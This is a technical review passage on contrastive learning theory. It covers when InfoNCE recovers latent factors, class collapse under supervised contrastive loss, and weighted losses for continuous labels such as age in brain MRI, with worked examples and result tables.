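The classifier learns its functions ψ_i, whereas InfoNCE usually compares embeddings with a fixed similarity such as the dot product. A fixed similarity limits how the embedding can distort the factors, so recovery can be more exact if the similarity suits the way positives spread around their anchors. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this for factors spread uniformly over the unit sphere. They assumed that an anchor with factors z has a positive with factors z̃ with probability proportional to e^{κ z·z̃}. This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which extends the von Mises distribution from the circle to spheres. Let h(z) = f(g(z)) be the map from the true factors to the embedding. The proof has three steps.

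1. As the number of negatives M grows, the loss minus log M approaches, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true distribution of positives p(z̃|z) and a distribution q(z̃|z) proportional to e^{h(z)·h(z̃)/τ}. Cross-entropy is the average of −log q over draws from p. As in the earlier derivation of the best similarity, the minimum requires the two distributions to agree.
2. If q equals p, the exponents must agree up to a term that does not depend on z̃. With an encoder whose outputs have length √(κτ), that term vanishes, and h(z)·h(z̃) = κτ z·z̃. The best encoder thus preserves every dot product up to one constant.
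3. Such a map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection and a change of scale. To see this, take perpendicular unit vectors e₁, …, e_N as axes. Their images are also perpendicular to one another and all have the same length. The dot products of h(z) with these images are fixed by the dot products of z with the axes, and they determine h(z) completely: h(z) = z₁h(e₁) + … + z_N h(e_N). This is linear in z.

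Zimmermann and colleagues proved a parallel result for factors that fill a box or another convex region, with a distance in place of the dot product. The best encoder's output is then a linear function of the true factors plus a shift. If rotation can change the distance, the linear part can only reorder the factors, flip their signs and rescale them. The sum of absolute differences is such a distance. It is 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 0), but a 45-degree rotation moves the second point to (0.71, 0.71) and raises the distance to 1.41. The Euclidean distance stays at 1, so it can't be used to distinguish the two layouts.

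The guarantee depends on knowing how positives spread, because the loss and the positives have to use the same distance. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), a review that covers this theorem, points out this limitation. The limitation matters most for CEBRA's time-only mode, where the user does not choose the spread.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much the assumptions matter using ten artificial factors. A network with three hidden layers and random weights mixed the factors, and a second network learned to undo the mixing. With all assumptions met, R² was 0.994, compared with 0.67 for regression on the mixed observations and 0.997 for a network trained to predict the true factors. R² stayed between 0.981 and 0.999 when they broke the assumptions by using non-uniform factors or positives that followed a different distribution from the one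 implied by the loss.

MCC was a stricter measure because it requires each coordinate to match a single factor. In the following tests, the true factors were uniformly distributed in a box.

| How positives spread | Encoder's output space | Distance in the loss | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (absolute differences) | Box | Absolute | 0.99 |
| Laplace | Box | Squared | 1.00 |
| Laplace | Unbounded | Absolute | 0.99 |
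| Laplace | Unbounded | Squared | 0.60 |
| Gaussian (squared differences) | Unbounded | Squared | 0.58 |
| Gaussian | Unbounded | Cubed | 0.44 |

The three low scores all come from an unbounded output space in which either the distribution of positives or the loss is the same in every direction, so nothing fixes the axes. The last encoder's MCC was lower than the 0.47 of the mixed observations themselves. Restricting the output to a box fixes the axes even when the loss uses squared distances, presumably because a rotated box no longer fits inside the original one. Whether the axes are fixed matters for reading or changing individual coordinates, but not for fitting a linear decoder.

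Recovery failed when the factors were too concentrated. Zimmermann and colleagues gradually concentrated the factors around one point while keeping the spread of the positives fixed. R² fell sharply once the factors as a whole were more concentrated than the positives around an anchor, because positives then no longer differ from negatives. Similarly, if a rat spent a whole session in one corner and the user accepted positives from anywhere within half a metre, every window would count as a positive.

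### Factors that change by unequal amounts

The von Mises–Fisher assumption gives every factor the same amount of variation between an anchor and its positive. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in *InfoNCE*, argue that the usual alterations of photographs violate it badly. Cropping can remove most of a picture, blurring changes it moderately, and neither changes what kind of object it shows. They gave each factor its own weight Λ_i, with a larger weight for a factor that changes less, and replaced the similarity in the loss with

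$$-\sum_i \hat\Lambda_i\,\bigl(f_i(x)-f_i(y)\bigr)^2,$$

where training adjusts the weights Λ̂_i together with the encoder. They call this loss AnInfoNCE, for anisotropic InfoNCE.

They proved that its best solution recovers the factors up to rotations among factors of equal weight. Unequal variation is therefore useful because it determines the axes. Suppose two factors have weights 5 and 25. A difference of 0.1 in the first contributes 0.05 to the weighted distance, and the same difference in the second contributes 0.25. After a 45-degree rotation, both would contribute 0.15, which would not match how often such pairs occur as positives.

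With ten artificial factors, five of one weight and five of another, AnInfoNCE recovered both groups over a wide range of weights. Ordinary InfoNCE had an R² of about zero for the group that varied more between positives. This happens because the embeddings lie on a sphere. With unbounded embeddings and squared distances, an encoder could stretch the steadier factors, as halving the width s stretched the line in the track example. On a sphere, every embedding has the same length, and the encoder lowers its loss by using that length for the factors that the positives share.

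Rusak and colleagues also generated images of handwritten digits from ten factors with weights between 5 and 50. R² was 0.997 with AnInfoNCE and 0.774 with InfoNCE. The true factors of photographs are unknown, so they measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect from the embedding which alterations a picture had undergone, where guessing gives 50%.

| Photographs | Loss | Accuracy for the object class | Average accuracy for the alterations |
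|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | InfoNCE | 90.9% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 88.4% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet (larger images, many classes) | InfoNCE | 68.2% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 59.0% | 79.3% |

AnInfoNCE kept more information but classified worse. To find out why, Rusak and colleagues used computer-rendered scenes with ten known factors. When they made positives by changing the factors directly, both losses led to perfect classification, and AnInfoNCE raised the R² of a nonlinear readout from 0.24 to 0.94. When they instead cropped and recoloured the images, AnInfoNCE raised the R² from 0.51 to 0.65 but lowered classification accuracy from 100% to 84%. They conclude that altered images do not follow the distribution that their loss assumes. On the digits, the distribution of factors in altered images sometimes had two separate peaks.

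The theorem predicts linear recovery, but on the rendered scenes a linear readout reached an R² of only 0.38, even when the learned space matched the true factors. A nonlinear readout reached 0.94.

### Factors that never change

Some pairing rules hold a factor completely fixed, as CEBRA's mixed mode does with running direction. These rules violate the *diversity condition* stated by Zaliaduonis and colleagues, which requires that the positives for almost every anchor can fall in any region of the latent space that the data occupy. The condition always holds under Zimmermann and colleagues' assumptions, because the von Mises–Fisher density is above zero everywhere.

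The condition is about which positive pairs are possible, however unlikely. If positives spread over about 10 degrees of heading, the opposite heading is e⁶⁶ times less likely than the anchor's own, so no such pair will occur in training. Recovery doesn't seem to need such pairs, since Zimmermann and colleagues obtained an R² above 0.99 with positives that stayed very close to their anchors, as long as every factor changed a little. The failures that Zaliaduonis and colleagues demonstrate come from a factor that does not change at all.

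Suppose the latent space is a sphere, and positives share the anchor's latitude but differ in longitude. With many negatives, the loss splits into two terms, as Wang and Isola showed in 2020. The alignment term falls as positives move closer to their anchors, and the uniformity term is lowest when the embeddings cover the sphere evenly. Zaliaduonis and colleagues distort the sphere by slightly shrinking the two coordinates perpendicular to its axis, then rescaling each point to unit length. For example, an anchor at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a positive at (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a dot product of 0.36. The first coordinate is the height, and the points are a quarter turn apart in longitude. Shrinking the last two coordinates by a tenth and rescaling raises the dot product to 0.41. The similarity of every positive pair rises in proportion to the shrinkage, but the uniformity term worsens only with the square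 of the shrinkage, because an even cover minimizes it. A small enough distortion therefore gives a strictly lower loss than any rotation of the true factors.

An encoder with enough freedom can ignore longitude entirely, so that every positive coincides with its anchor. It can also map latitude to a curve wound so densely around the sphere that it covers the surface almost evenly. This brings both terms of the loss close to their best values, but a linear readout of the embedding would recover neither latitude nor longitude.

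Something similar may have happened in the experiments. Zaliaduonis and colleagues sampled factors from a sphere in three dimensions, passed them through five different functions g, and trained a general-purpose network with InfoNCE. They repeated the training with the first factor fixed in all positive pairs. The table gives the R² averaged over five runs.

| Function g | All factors vary | One factor fixed | Fixed, repaired loss | Fixed, tailored encoder |
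|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (no change) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Random invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral twist | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

In the first row, the observations are the true factors, and an encoder that returned its input unchanged would score 1.00. Training moved the network away from that solution. The spiral result of 0.72 had a standard deviation of 0.33 across runs.

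The repaired loss takes its negatives from the same circle of latitude as the anchor. Positives and negatives then cover the same region, and every rotation of the true factors reaches the lowest possible loss if κ = 1/τ. Because the loss never compares points at different latitudes, an encoder can also reach this minimum by turning each circle by a different angle, which leaves every relevant dot product unchanged. This is consistent with the R² of about 0.6, which is much better than before but far from full recovery. The repair also requires knowing which windows or pictures share the fixed factors. Zaliaduonis and colleagues suggest using further alterations of the same picture instead, which takes a lot of memory, and they present the loss more as a diagnostic tool than a practical method.

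If many maps have an equally low loss, the encoder's architecture influences which one training finds. The tailored encoders in the last column were designed to invert the given g, and with them ordinary InfoNCE recovered the factors almost perfectly in three of four cases. But building such an encoder requires knowing how the data were generated, so these numbers are an upper limit on what a good choice of architecture can contribute.

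Zaliaduonis and colleagues compared three networks of about 11 million parameters each on CIFAR-10 photographs. ResNet-18 processes neighbouring pixels together, a vision transformer has a weaker built-in preference for nearby pixels, and a plain multilayer network has none. Under all three sets of alterations they tried, linear classification accuracy was highest for the ResNet and lowest for the plain network. The gap between those two was moderate with all alterations together and grew considerably without cropping, as the researchers expected if architecture compensates for missing diversity. This is weak evidence about recovery of the true factors, because classification accuracy does not measure whether an embedding matches them and convolutional networks are better suited to photographs for many other reasons.

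### Recovery or invariance

Many researchers explain contrastive learning by saying that the encoder keeps whatever an anchor and its positive have in common and discards whatever differs. Zaliaduonis and colleagues call this the invariance explanation and contrast it with the recovery explanation.

In 2021, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a theorem for the invariance account. It divides the factors into *content*, which is identical in both members of a pair, and *style*, which changes. The best encoder recovers the content as a block, meaning its output is an invertible function of all the content factors together, but individual coordinates may not match individual factors. The factors need not be independent, and style may depend on content, but the number of content factors must be known. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026), which deals with pairs from different kinds of data, still describes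 contrastive learning in these terms.

The invariance and recovery accounts differ on whether the encoder keeps a factor that differs between positives. In Zimmermann and colleagues' tests, all ten factors differed in every positive pair, so under a strict invariance account the encoder would keep none of them, but it recovered all ten. This is the clearest evidence for recovery, though it comes from artificial data.

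Evidence from photographs mostly goes against recovery of the true factors. In Rusak and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, a classifier on the final output of an InfoNCE encoder detected the alterations only 51.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The layer before the final one, which practitioners normally use, kept somewhat more information about them. In their artificial data, InfoNCE also dropped the strongly varying factors, but a loss with adjustable weights fully recovered the factors from the same pairs. The pairs therefore contained the information, and the encoder dropped it because the loss did not match the pairs.

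Both accounts predict that the embedding will contain the object class, because alterations leave it unchanged, so good object classification does not help to decide between them. Accuracy drops when AnInfoNCE recovers more of the true factors, which is harder to reconcile with Zimmermann and colleagues' suggestion that contrastive learning succeeds in practice because it approximately inverts the generating process. Discarding information seems to be part of the success, at least on the standard image benchmarks.

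Zaliaduonis and colleagues prefer the recovery account because invariance alone does not explain which factors count as a nuisance, and a discarded factor may matter for a later task. Their results with a fixed factor do not clearly favour the recovery account, because an R² near zero could mean that the encoder lost everything or, as invariance predicts, that it kept the fixed factor in the tangled form described above. A nonlinear readout of the fixed factor alone would distinguish the two.

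The accounts seem to describe different pairings, which differ in the weights Λ_i. Equal weights give Zimmermann and colleagues' setting. If some weights grow without limit, the corresponding factors stop varying within a pair and become content, which gives von Kügelgen and colleagues' setting. Most real pairs probably lie between the two. The rats' position changes considerably in 250 milliseconds and their alertness hardly at all, so an encoder trained on time alone should preserve alertness better than position if its embeddings are confined to a sphere.

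### Limited negatives and limited data

All these theorems assume unlimited data, and those about InfoNCE also assume unlimited negatives. Whiteley (2026), in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, bounded the error that comes from a finite number of negatives k. For embeddings of length one and the form of the loss that CEBRA uses, the loss lies below its limiting value by at most

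$$\frac{(e^{2/\tau}-1)^2}{8k}.$$

With 512 negatives, this bound is 0.01 at temperature 1 and 0.70 at temperature 0.5. At 0.1 the formula gives a number too large to be useful, which leaves only a separate bound of 2/τ, here 20. Whiteley also constructed an example in which the required number of negatives grows exponentially as the temperature falls. Practitioners often choose temperatures between 0.07 and 0.5, where the limit may be a poor guide to what training minimises.

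A high temperature also has a drawback, because it limits how large a ratio p(y|x)/p(y) an encoder can represent. With embeddings of length one, the maximum is e^{2/τ}, which is 7.4 at temperature 1. In the example of sixteen stretches of track, the ratio for a matching window was sixteen, which an encoder on the sphere can reach only if the temperature is below about 0.72.

*On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Lyu and Fu, 2022) gives the first finite-sample bound for the auxiliary-variable theorem. It measures failure by the mixed derivatives ∂²z_i/∂y_j∂y_k, which the proof shows are zero with unlimited data. If the network can represent the ideal score exactly, the bound on the squared size of these derivatives shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.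 The bound is larger when the label barely changes the factors' distributions, and its constants increase exponentially with the size of the network's weights. It shows that recovery improves with data, but it can't be used to decide how long to record.

Recovery suffers when the network is too small to represent the ideal score, or so large that it fits chance patterns in the sample. Lyu and Fu tested this with two factors, five time segments (the minimum the theorem requires) and hidden layers of 4 to 512 units. Recovery improved up to 64 units and then declined. In a similar test with two recordings instead of a label, the decline began at 128 units with 5,000 samples and at 256 units with 10,000. This agrees with jgraving's finding that memorised labels are a problem of small data sets and large networks.

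Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, claims that the number of samples needed for an MCC of 1 − ε is proportional to d/(ε²Δ), where d is the number of factors and Δ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the factors' distributions under two label values. The error ε should then fall with the square root of the sample size, so ten times the data would cut it by about two thirds. In Jiang's best experiment, ten times the data would have cut it by 0.3%. Jiang attributes the discrepancy to imperfect training, but the theorem has a deeper problem, because it requires only that Δ be above zero. Gaussian factors whose means alone shift between segments satisfy this, and Khemakhem and colleagues showed that such factors can be recovered at best up to a rotation, even with unlimited data.

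## What class labels do to the geometry

In Hyvärinen and colleagues' theorem, a class label helps because the factors' distributions differ between classes. A more common use of class labels is to let them choose the pairs outright, so that any two samples of the same class form a positive pair. CEBRA does this with discrete labels such as running direction. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, did it with photographs, using the loss

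$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}.$$

Here z_i is the embedding of anchor i, scaled to length one. A(i) contains every other sample in the batch, and P(i) contains those with the anchor's class.

Suppose a batch contains three photographs, two of cats and one of a lorry. Khosla and colleagues make two altered versions of each, which gives six samples. If the anchor is one version of cat 1, P(i) has three members and A(i) has five. With a temperature of 0.5 and some invented similarities, the terms are as follows.

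| Other sample | Similarity to anchor | Share of the sum | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1, other version | 0.9 | 46% | +0.12 |
| Cat 2, first version | 0.5 | 21% | −0.13 |
| Cat 2, second version | 0.4 | 17% | −0.16 |
| Lorry, first version | 0.1 | 9% | +0.09 |
| Lorry, second version | 0.0 | 8% | +0.08 |

The anchor's loss is the average of −log(share) over the three cats, 1.38. The slope is the share itself for the lorry, and the share minus one third for each cat. Training pulls samples with a negative slope towards the anchor and pushes those with a positive slope away. It pulls cat 2 towards cat 1, whereas ordinary InfoNCE would treat cat 2 as a negative. It also pushes the anchor slightly away from the other version of its own picture, because that sample's share is above a third. The loss favours equal similarity to all members of the class.

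Khosla and colleagues compute the loss on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which they discard after training. They then fit a linear classifier to the layer before the head. On ImageNet, this reached 81.4% accuracy with a large network, 0.8 points above the best result for the same network trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss.

### One point per class

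With K equally common classes, a sample from another class is never a positive, so the optimal score for that pair is log 0, or minus infinity. No two points on a sphere can have that score, so the layout of the representations depends on how close the encoder can get to it.

*Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) found that, for K equally common classes, the supervised contrastive loss reaches its minimum if and only if all samples of a class share one embedding and the K resulting points are the corners of a regular simplex centred on the origin. A regular simplex is a shape whose corners are all equally far apart, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. The result assumes that the encoder can produce any arrangement of points and that the embedding space has at least K − 1 dimensions.

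If each of K classes is represented by a unit vector, the squared length of the vectors' sum is K plus the sum of the cosines of all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. It cannot be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1). The loss contains e^{cosine/τ} for each pair of classes, and because the exponential curves upward, the sum of these terms for a given average cosine is smallest when all the cosines are equal. The best arrangement therefore has a cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1) for every pair.

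| Classes K | Cosine between classes | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 180° |
| 3 | −0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | −0.11 | 96.4° |
| 100 | −0.01 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 90.1° |

For cat, dog and lorry, the corners could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). An encoder could instead put cat and dog 90 degrees apart and lorry 135 degrees from both, because cats look more like dogs than like lorries. At a temperature of 0.5, and leaving out a constant that depends on the batch size, the loss is 0.095 for the equilateral triangle and 0.125 for the second arrangement.

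Graf and colleagues' full proof is harder, because the best arrangement for a single batch depends on how many samples of each class it contains. They checked the result by moving twelve points in three classes around a circle to minimise the loss over all 167,960 possible batches of nine. The average loss was 12.12016, compared with a theoretical minimum of 12.12015. They also proved that cross-entropy leads to the same simplex if the length of the embeddings is bounded. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) includes a proof for a variant of the loss whose negatives come only from other classes.

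### Distances that do not come from the data

At this optimum, "cat" is exactly as far from "dog" as from "lorry", and the embedding contains no information about breed, pose or background. Swapping the positions of any two classes leaves the loss unchanged. If a researcher divided the rats' track into sixteen stretches and used the stretch number as a discrete label, the best encoder with fifteen or more embedding dimensions would put the first stretch as far from its neighbour as from the last stretch. In three dimensions, sixteen points cannot form a simplex, but swapping two stretches would still leave the loss unchanged.

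The likely explanation is that same-class pairs violate the diversity condition, because they never include two different classes. The pairs therefore contain no information about which classes resemble each other, and the geometry of the sphere determines the spacing between classes. This is an inference from two results, since Graf and colleagues' proof does not involve the diversity condition.

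In *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026) give each pair of samples a weight w for how strongly it counts as positive. They show that the optimal cosine similarity between two representations is 1 + τ log w, where τ is the temperature, provided that points on the sphere can satisfy all these values at once. Suppose same-class pairs have weight 1, cat–dog pairs 0.2, and pairs of either animal with a lorry 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the cat–dog angle is then 79 degrees and the lorry is 120 degrees from both. The distances between classes now differ because the user chose different weights for them. Each class still shrinks to one point, because a weight of 1 requires a cosine of 1.

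Vock and colleagues also show that when the classes differ in size, the supervised loss still has a unique optimum, but the angle between two classes depends on their sizes and on no other property of the classes. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the rare classes fall below a threshold frequency and their points merge into one.

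### How close trained networks come

Graf and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The loss was 824.731 after 100,000 steps and 824.523 after 500,000, close to its minimum of 824.487. The classes were still closer together than the theorem predicts. Graf and colleagues attribute this to the network's last operation, a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Vectors without negative entries cannot be more than 90 degrees apart, and the predicted angle between any two of ten classes is 96.4 degrees.

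Kini, Vakilian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Symmetric Neural-Collapse Representations with Supervised Contrastive Loss* that, with a final ReLU, the arrangement that minimizes the loss has all classes at right angles to one another, whatever their sizes. Their networks converged towards this arrangement on four image data sets, even when the largest classes had a hundred times as many images as the smallest.

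Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, measured the effective rank of the class means, which indicates how many directions they spread out in. With the supervised contrastive loss, it was 9.0 on CIFAR-10, where the ideal simplex has 9, and 66.7 on CIFAR-100, where the simplex has 99. The average squared distance between training images of the same class was 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.34 on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.2 and 2.0 between the corners of the simplex. Training images of the same class thus collapse most of the way to a single point, but even spacing between classes is harder to reach when there are many classes.

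The theorem applies to any set of labels, including random ones, so a simplex on training data does not show that the labels describe anything real. Random labels are hard to fit, though. When Graf and colleagues flipped more than 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels, a network trained with the supervised contrastive loss could no longer fit the training set in the steps allowed.

### What collapse removes

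How useful the representation is later depends on whether new samples collapse too. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, using a linear model with a related loss. Every solution that minimizes this loss collapses the training samples. Some of these solutions still separate subclasses in new data, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent tends towards such simple solutions.

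They then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with 20 broad labels, each covering five of the 100 fine classes. They tested how well a linear classifier could identify the fine classes of new images from the embeddings. Fine accuracy rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while broad accuracy never dropped. In their comparison of losses, the supervised loss alone gave 26.1% fine accuracy. Embeddings that perfectly encoded only the broad class would give 20%, by guessing among its five fine classes, so the collapse was nearly complete.

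Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of test on several data sets in *Perfectly Balanced*. Their within-class term treats altered versions of one picture as positives and other pictures of the same class as negatives. For the last column, they supplemented the contrastive embedding with one from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each picture.

| Data set | Broad → fine classes | InfoNCE, no labels | Supervised loss | With within-class term | With autoencoder as well |
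|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 → 10 | 77.6% | 51.8% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 → 100 | 60.5% | 56.1% | 58.7% | 65.0% |
| MNIST (digits) | 2 → 10 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 → 200 | 44.9% | 43.9% | 45.8% | 49.6% |

On CIFAR-10, training with the labels "animal" and "vehicle" lowered fine accuracy by 26 points compared with using no labels, but accuracy was still far above the 20% that complete collapse would allow. On CIFAR-100, with the same 20 broad classes, Chen and colleagues' supervised encoder reached 56.1% and Xue and colleagues' reached 26.1%. The two groups trained their networks differently, so how much information about the fine classes survives seems to depend heavily on training details that the theorem leaves out.

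### Remedies

The most common way to prevent class collapse is to mix the supervised loss with ordinary InfoNCE. Xue and colleagues raised fine-label accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 26.1% to 41.4% by giving InfoNCE a weight of 0.2. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact threshold this weight, α, must exceed. With ten classes and many samples per class, the classes keep some spread if α exceeds 0.80 at a temperature of 0.9, or 0.55 at a temperature of 0.5. At the common temperature of 0.1, almost any positive weight is enough.

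Representations can avoid exact collapse and still have little spread within classes. Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at temperature 0.1 and tested it on eleven other classification tasks. On the sphere, the within-class and between-class variances add up to at most 1.

| Weight α of InfoNCE | Variance within classes | Average accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
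| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.830 | 63.1% |

The best mixture was only one point better than the supervised loss alone. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues measured variance at the output of the projection head but accuracy in the layer before it, which retains more information. The gain also depends on how fine the labels are. A hundred classes already capture much of the detail a later task needs, while labels as broad as "animal" and "vehicle" leave out nearly all of it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the gain from the within-class term fell from 25.3 points with two broad classes to 2.6 with twenty.

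Spreading out a class's samples doesn't by itself restore the lost factors. At Lee and colleagues' optimum, all samples within a class are equally far from one another, so two tabbies are no closer than a tabby and a Persian. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own loss, which doesn't change when samples of the same class swap positions, if the encoder is flexible enough. Something else has to bring similar samples together. Altered copies of each picture help, and accuracy fell by 35.4 points when Chen and colleagues left them out. Lee and colleagues also object that the within-class term alone can be at its minimum when samples are closer to other classes than to their own, and they recommend ordinary InfoNCE instead.

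Label hierarchies can help set the spacing between classes. *Climbing the label tree* (2025) uses medical images whose labels form a tree, and gives pairs more weight the deeper their lowest shared branch lies. This reduced the number of distances that contradicted the tree without reducing classification accuracy. *Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses one encoder with a separate projection head for each level of labels, so collapse at the broad level need not remove the fine distinctions. Both methods need someone to supply the hierarchy.

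Stopping early needs no extra labels, and the rise and fall in Xue and colleagues' experiment suggests that it should work, but it is hard to know when to stop. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) describes a rule for an encoder trained through a classifier. Every five epochs, the rule divides the scatter within classes by the scatter between them, and it stops training if the ratio is below 0.05 or has risen five times in a row. Training ends at epoch 200 at the latest. In most runs the rule stopped within 50 epochs of the best checkpoint, which is a wide margin in a run of at most 200.

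### When clusters are useful, and the gaps between them

Collapse does little harm to recognition of the trained classes and can improve it. Koromilas and colleagues classified images by the nearest class mean, with no further training. This method matched a trained linear classifier on three data sets and beat it by two points on a fourth.

Koromilas and colleagues also designed classification losses that come closer to the simplex than cross-entropy does. One of these losses raised average accuracy on eight other tasks from 67.0% to 70.7%, and when the largest CIFAR-10 class had a hundred times as many images as the smallest, accuracy rose from 70.2% to 76.3%. The encoders in the first comparison had learned a thousand fine-grained classes, and the researchers note that collapse may still hurt when a task requires distinctions within a class. Tight clusters also help when there are only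 a few labelled examples per class. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that samples need to be tightly clustered only along the directions that separate the classes, and can vary along the others.

Clustered embeddings are poorly suited to interpolation. With ten classes, two corners of the simplex are 96 degrees apart, so the point halfway between them is 48 degrees from the nearest class. On CIFAR-10, Koromilas and colleagues found that two training images of the same class were typically about 18 degrees apart. The middle of the path is therefore *off-manifold*, meaning far from any embedding of real data, and a decoder trained on real embeddings has not been trained on points there. Moving within a cluster is no more informative, because collapse has removed pose, size and other variation within the class.

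Adding classes does not close the gaps between corners. With a thousand classes, the corners are still 90 degrees apart, and the point halfway between two of them is 45 degrees from each. Continuous position labels produce a straight line, which has no such gaps.

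## What continuous labels and stimulus parameters do to the geometry

Age, position on a track and the angle of a visual grating (a pattern of parallel stripes) all have an order and a distance. Pairing samples by class discards both, as the example of the sixteen stretches of track showed, and making the classes wider only moves the problem to their boundaries. *Contrastive learning for regression in multi-site brain age prediction* (2022) argues that there is no obvious place to put a cut-off on the label difference. With a cut-off of five years, a 25-year-old is a positive for an anchor aged 20 and a 26-year-old is a negative.

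The distance measure also has to suit the label. A grating looks the same after half a turn, so stripes at 175 degrees are 10 degrees away from stripes at 5 degrees, though subtracting the angles gives 170.

CEBRA handles continuous labels by drawing positives whose labels are close to the anchor's. The methods below compare the anchor with a whole batch and use the labels, or known changes in them, to decide how the loss treats each sample.

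### Weighting pairs by label similarity

Dufumier, Gori and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning with Continuous Proxy Meta-Data for 3D MRI Classification*, introduced the y-aware InfoNCE loss for brain scans that came with the participant's age. For anchor i it is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\sum_{k}\frac{w_{ik}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}\,\log\frac{e^{z_i\cdot z'_k/\tau}}{\frac1n\sum_{j}e^{z_i\cdot z'_j/\tau}},\qquad w_{ik}=e^{-(y_i-y_k)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

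Here y is the age, and z and z′ are the unit-length embeddings of two altered versions of each scan. The weight w sets how much each scan in the batch counts as a positive. As σ shrinks to zero, only the anchor's own altered copy keeps any weight, and the loss becomes ordinary InfoNCE. As σ grows without limit, all scans count as one class.

The example batch has four people aged 20, 25, 40 and 70, and the first is the anchor. Dufumier and colleagues set σ to 5 years and the temperature τ to 0.1. The last column uses Vock and colleagues' result that the ideal cosine is 1 + τ log w.

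| Age | Weight w | Share of the total weight | Ideal cosine with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the anchor's other copy) | 1 | 62% | 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 38% | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.0003 | 0.02% | 0.20 |
| 70 | about 10⁻²² | 0% | −4.00 |

A cosine cannot be −4, but the problem also arises with small age gaps. The ideal cosines make the straight-line distance between two embeddings proportional to the age difference, so the embeddings of three different ages would have to lie on one straight line. But the embeddings lie on a sphere, which a straight line meets in at most two points. Vock and colleagues prove more generally that the y-aware loss cannot reach its lower bound unless the labels lie on a hypersphere. A single-number label such as age meets this condition only if it takes just two values.

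Training therefore produces a compromise, presumably a curve along the sphere. Replacing the cosine with the negative squared distance removes the conflict, and the same weights give the evenly spaced line derived earlier for CEBRA's Gaussian sampling. Vock and colleagues tested this with two-dimensional embeddings of handwritten digits, using stroke thickness as the label. The y-aware embeddings followed the spherical shape imposed by the cosine. With squared distances, the encoder recovered a line, and after the best rotation and shift the embedding explained 85% of the variance of the ideal layout.

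Dufumier and colleagues pre-trained their encoder on 10,000 scans of healthy people from 13 public data sets and more than 70 scanners, then fine-tuned it on small data sets to tell patients from healthy controls. The table gives the AUC in percent, the probability that the model ranks a random patient above a random control (guessing gives 50). The numbers of training subjects are in brackets.

| Pre-training | Schizophrenia (100) | (500) | Bipolar disorder (100) | (500) | Alzheimer's (100) | (300) |
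|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7 | 86.9 | 64.8 | 72.3 | 92.1 | 94.2 |
| InfoNCE, no age | 70.8 | 86.4 | 60.6 | 68.0 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| Predicting age directly | 74.1 | 86.9 | 65.8 | 73.0 | 94.0 | 96.1 |
| y-aware | 76.3 | 88.1 | 65.4 | 73.3 | 93.9 | 96.8 |

The y-aware loss beat InfoNCE by 1.8 to 5.5 points, but it beat direct age prediction by at most 2.3 points and did slightly worse in two comparisons. The y-aware results had standard deviations of 1.3 to 4.3 points. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from using age at all, and little from how the loss uses it. The advantage was more consistent when Dufumier and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only a linear classifier.

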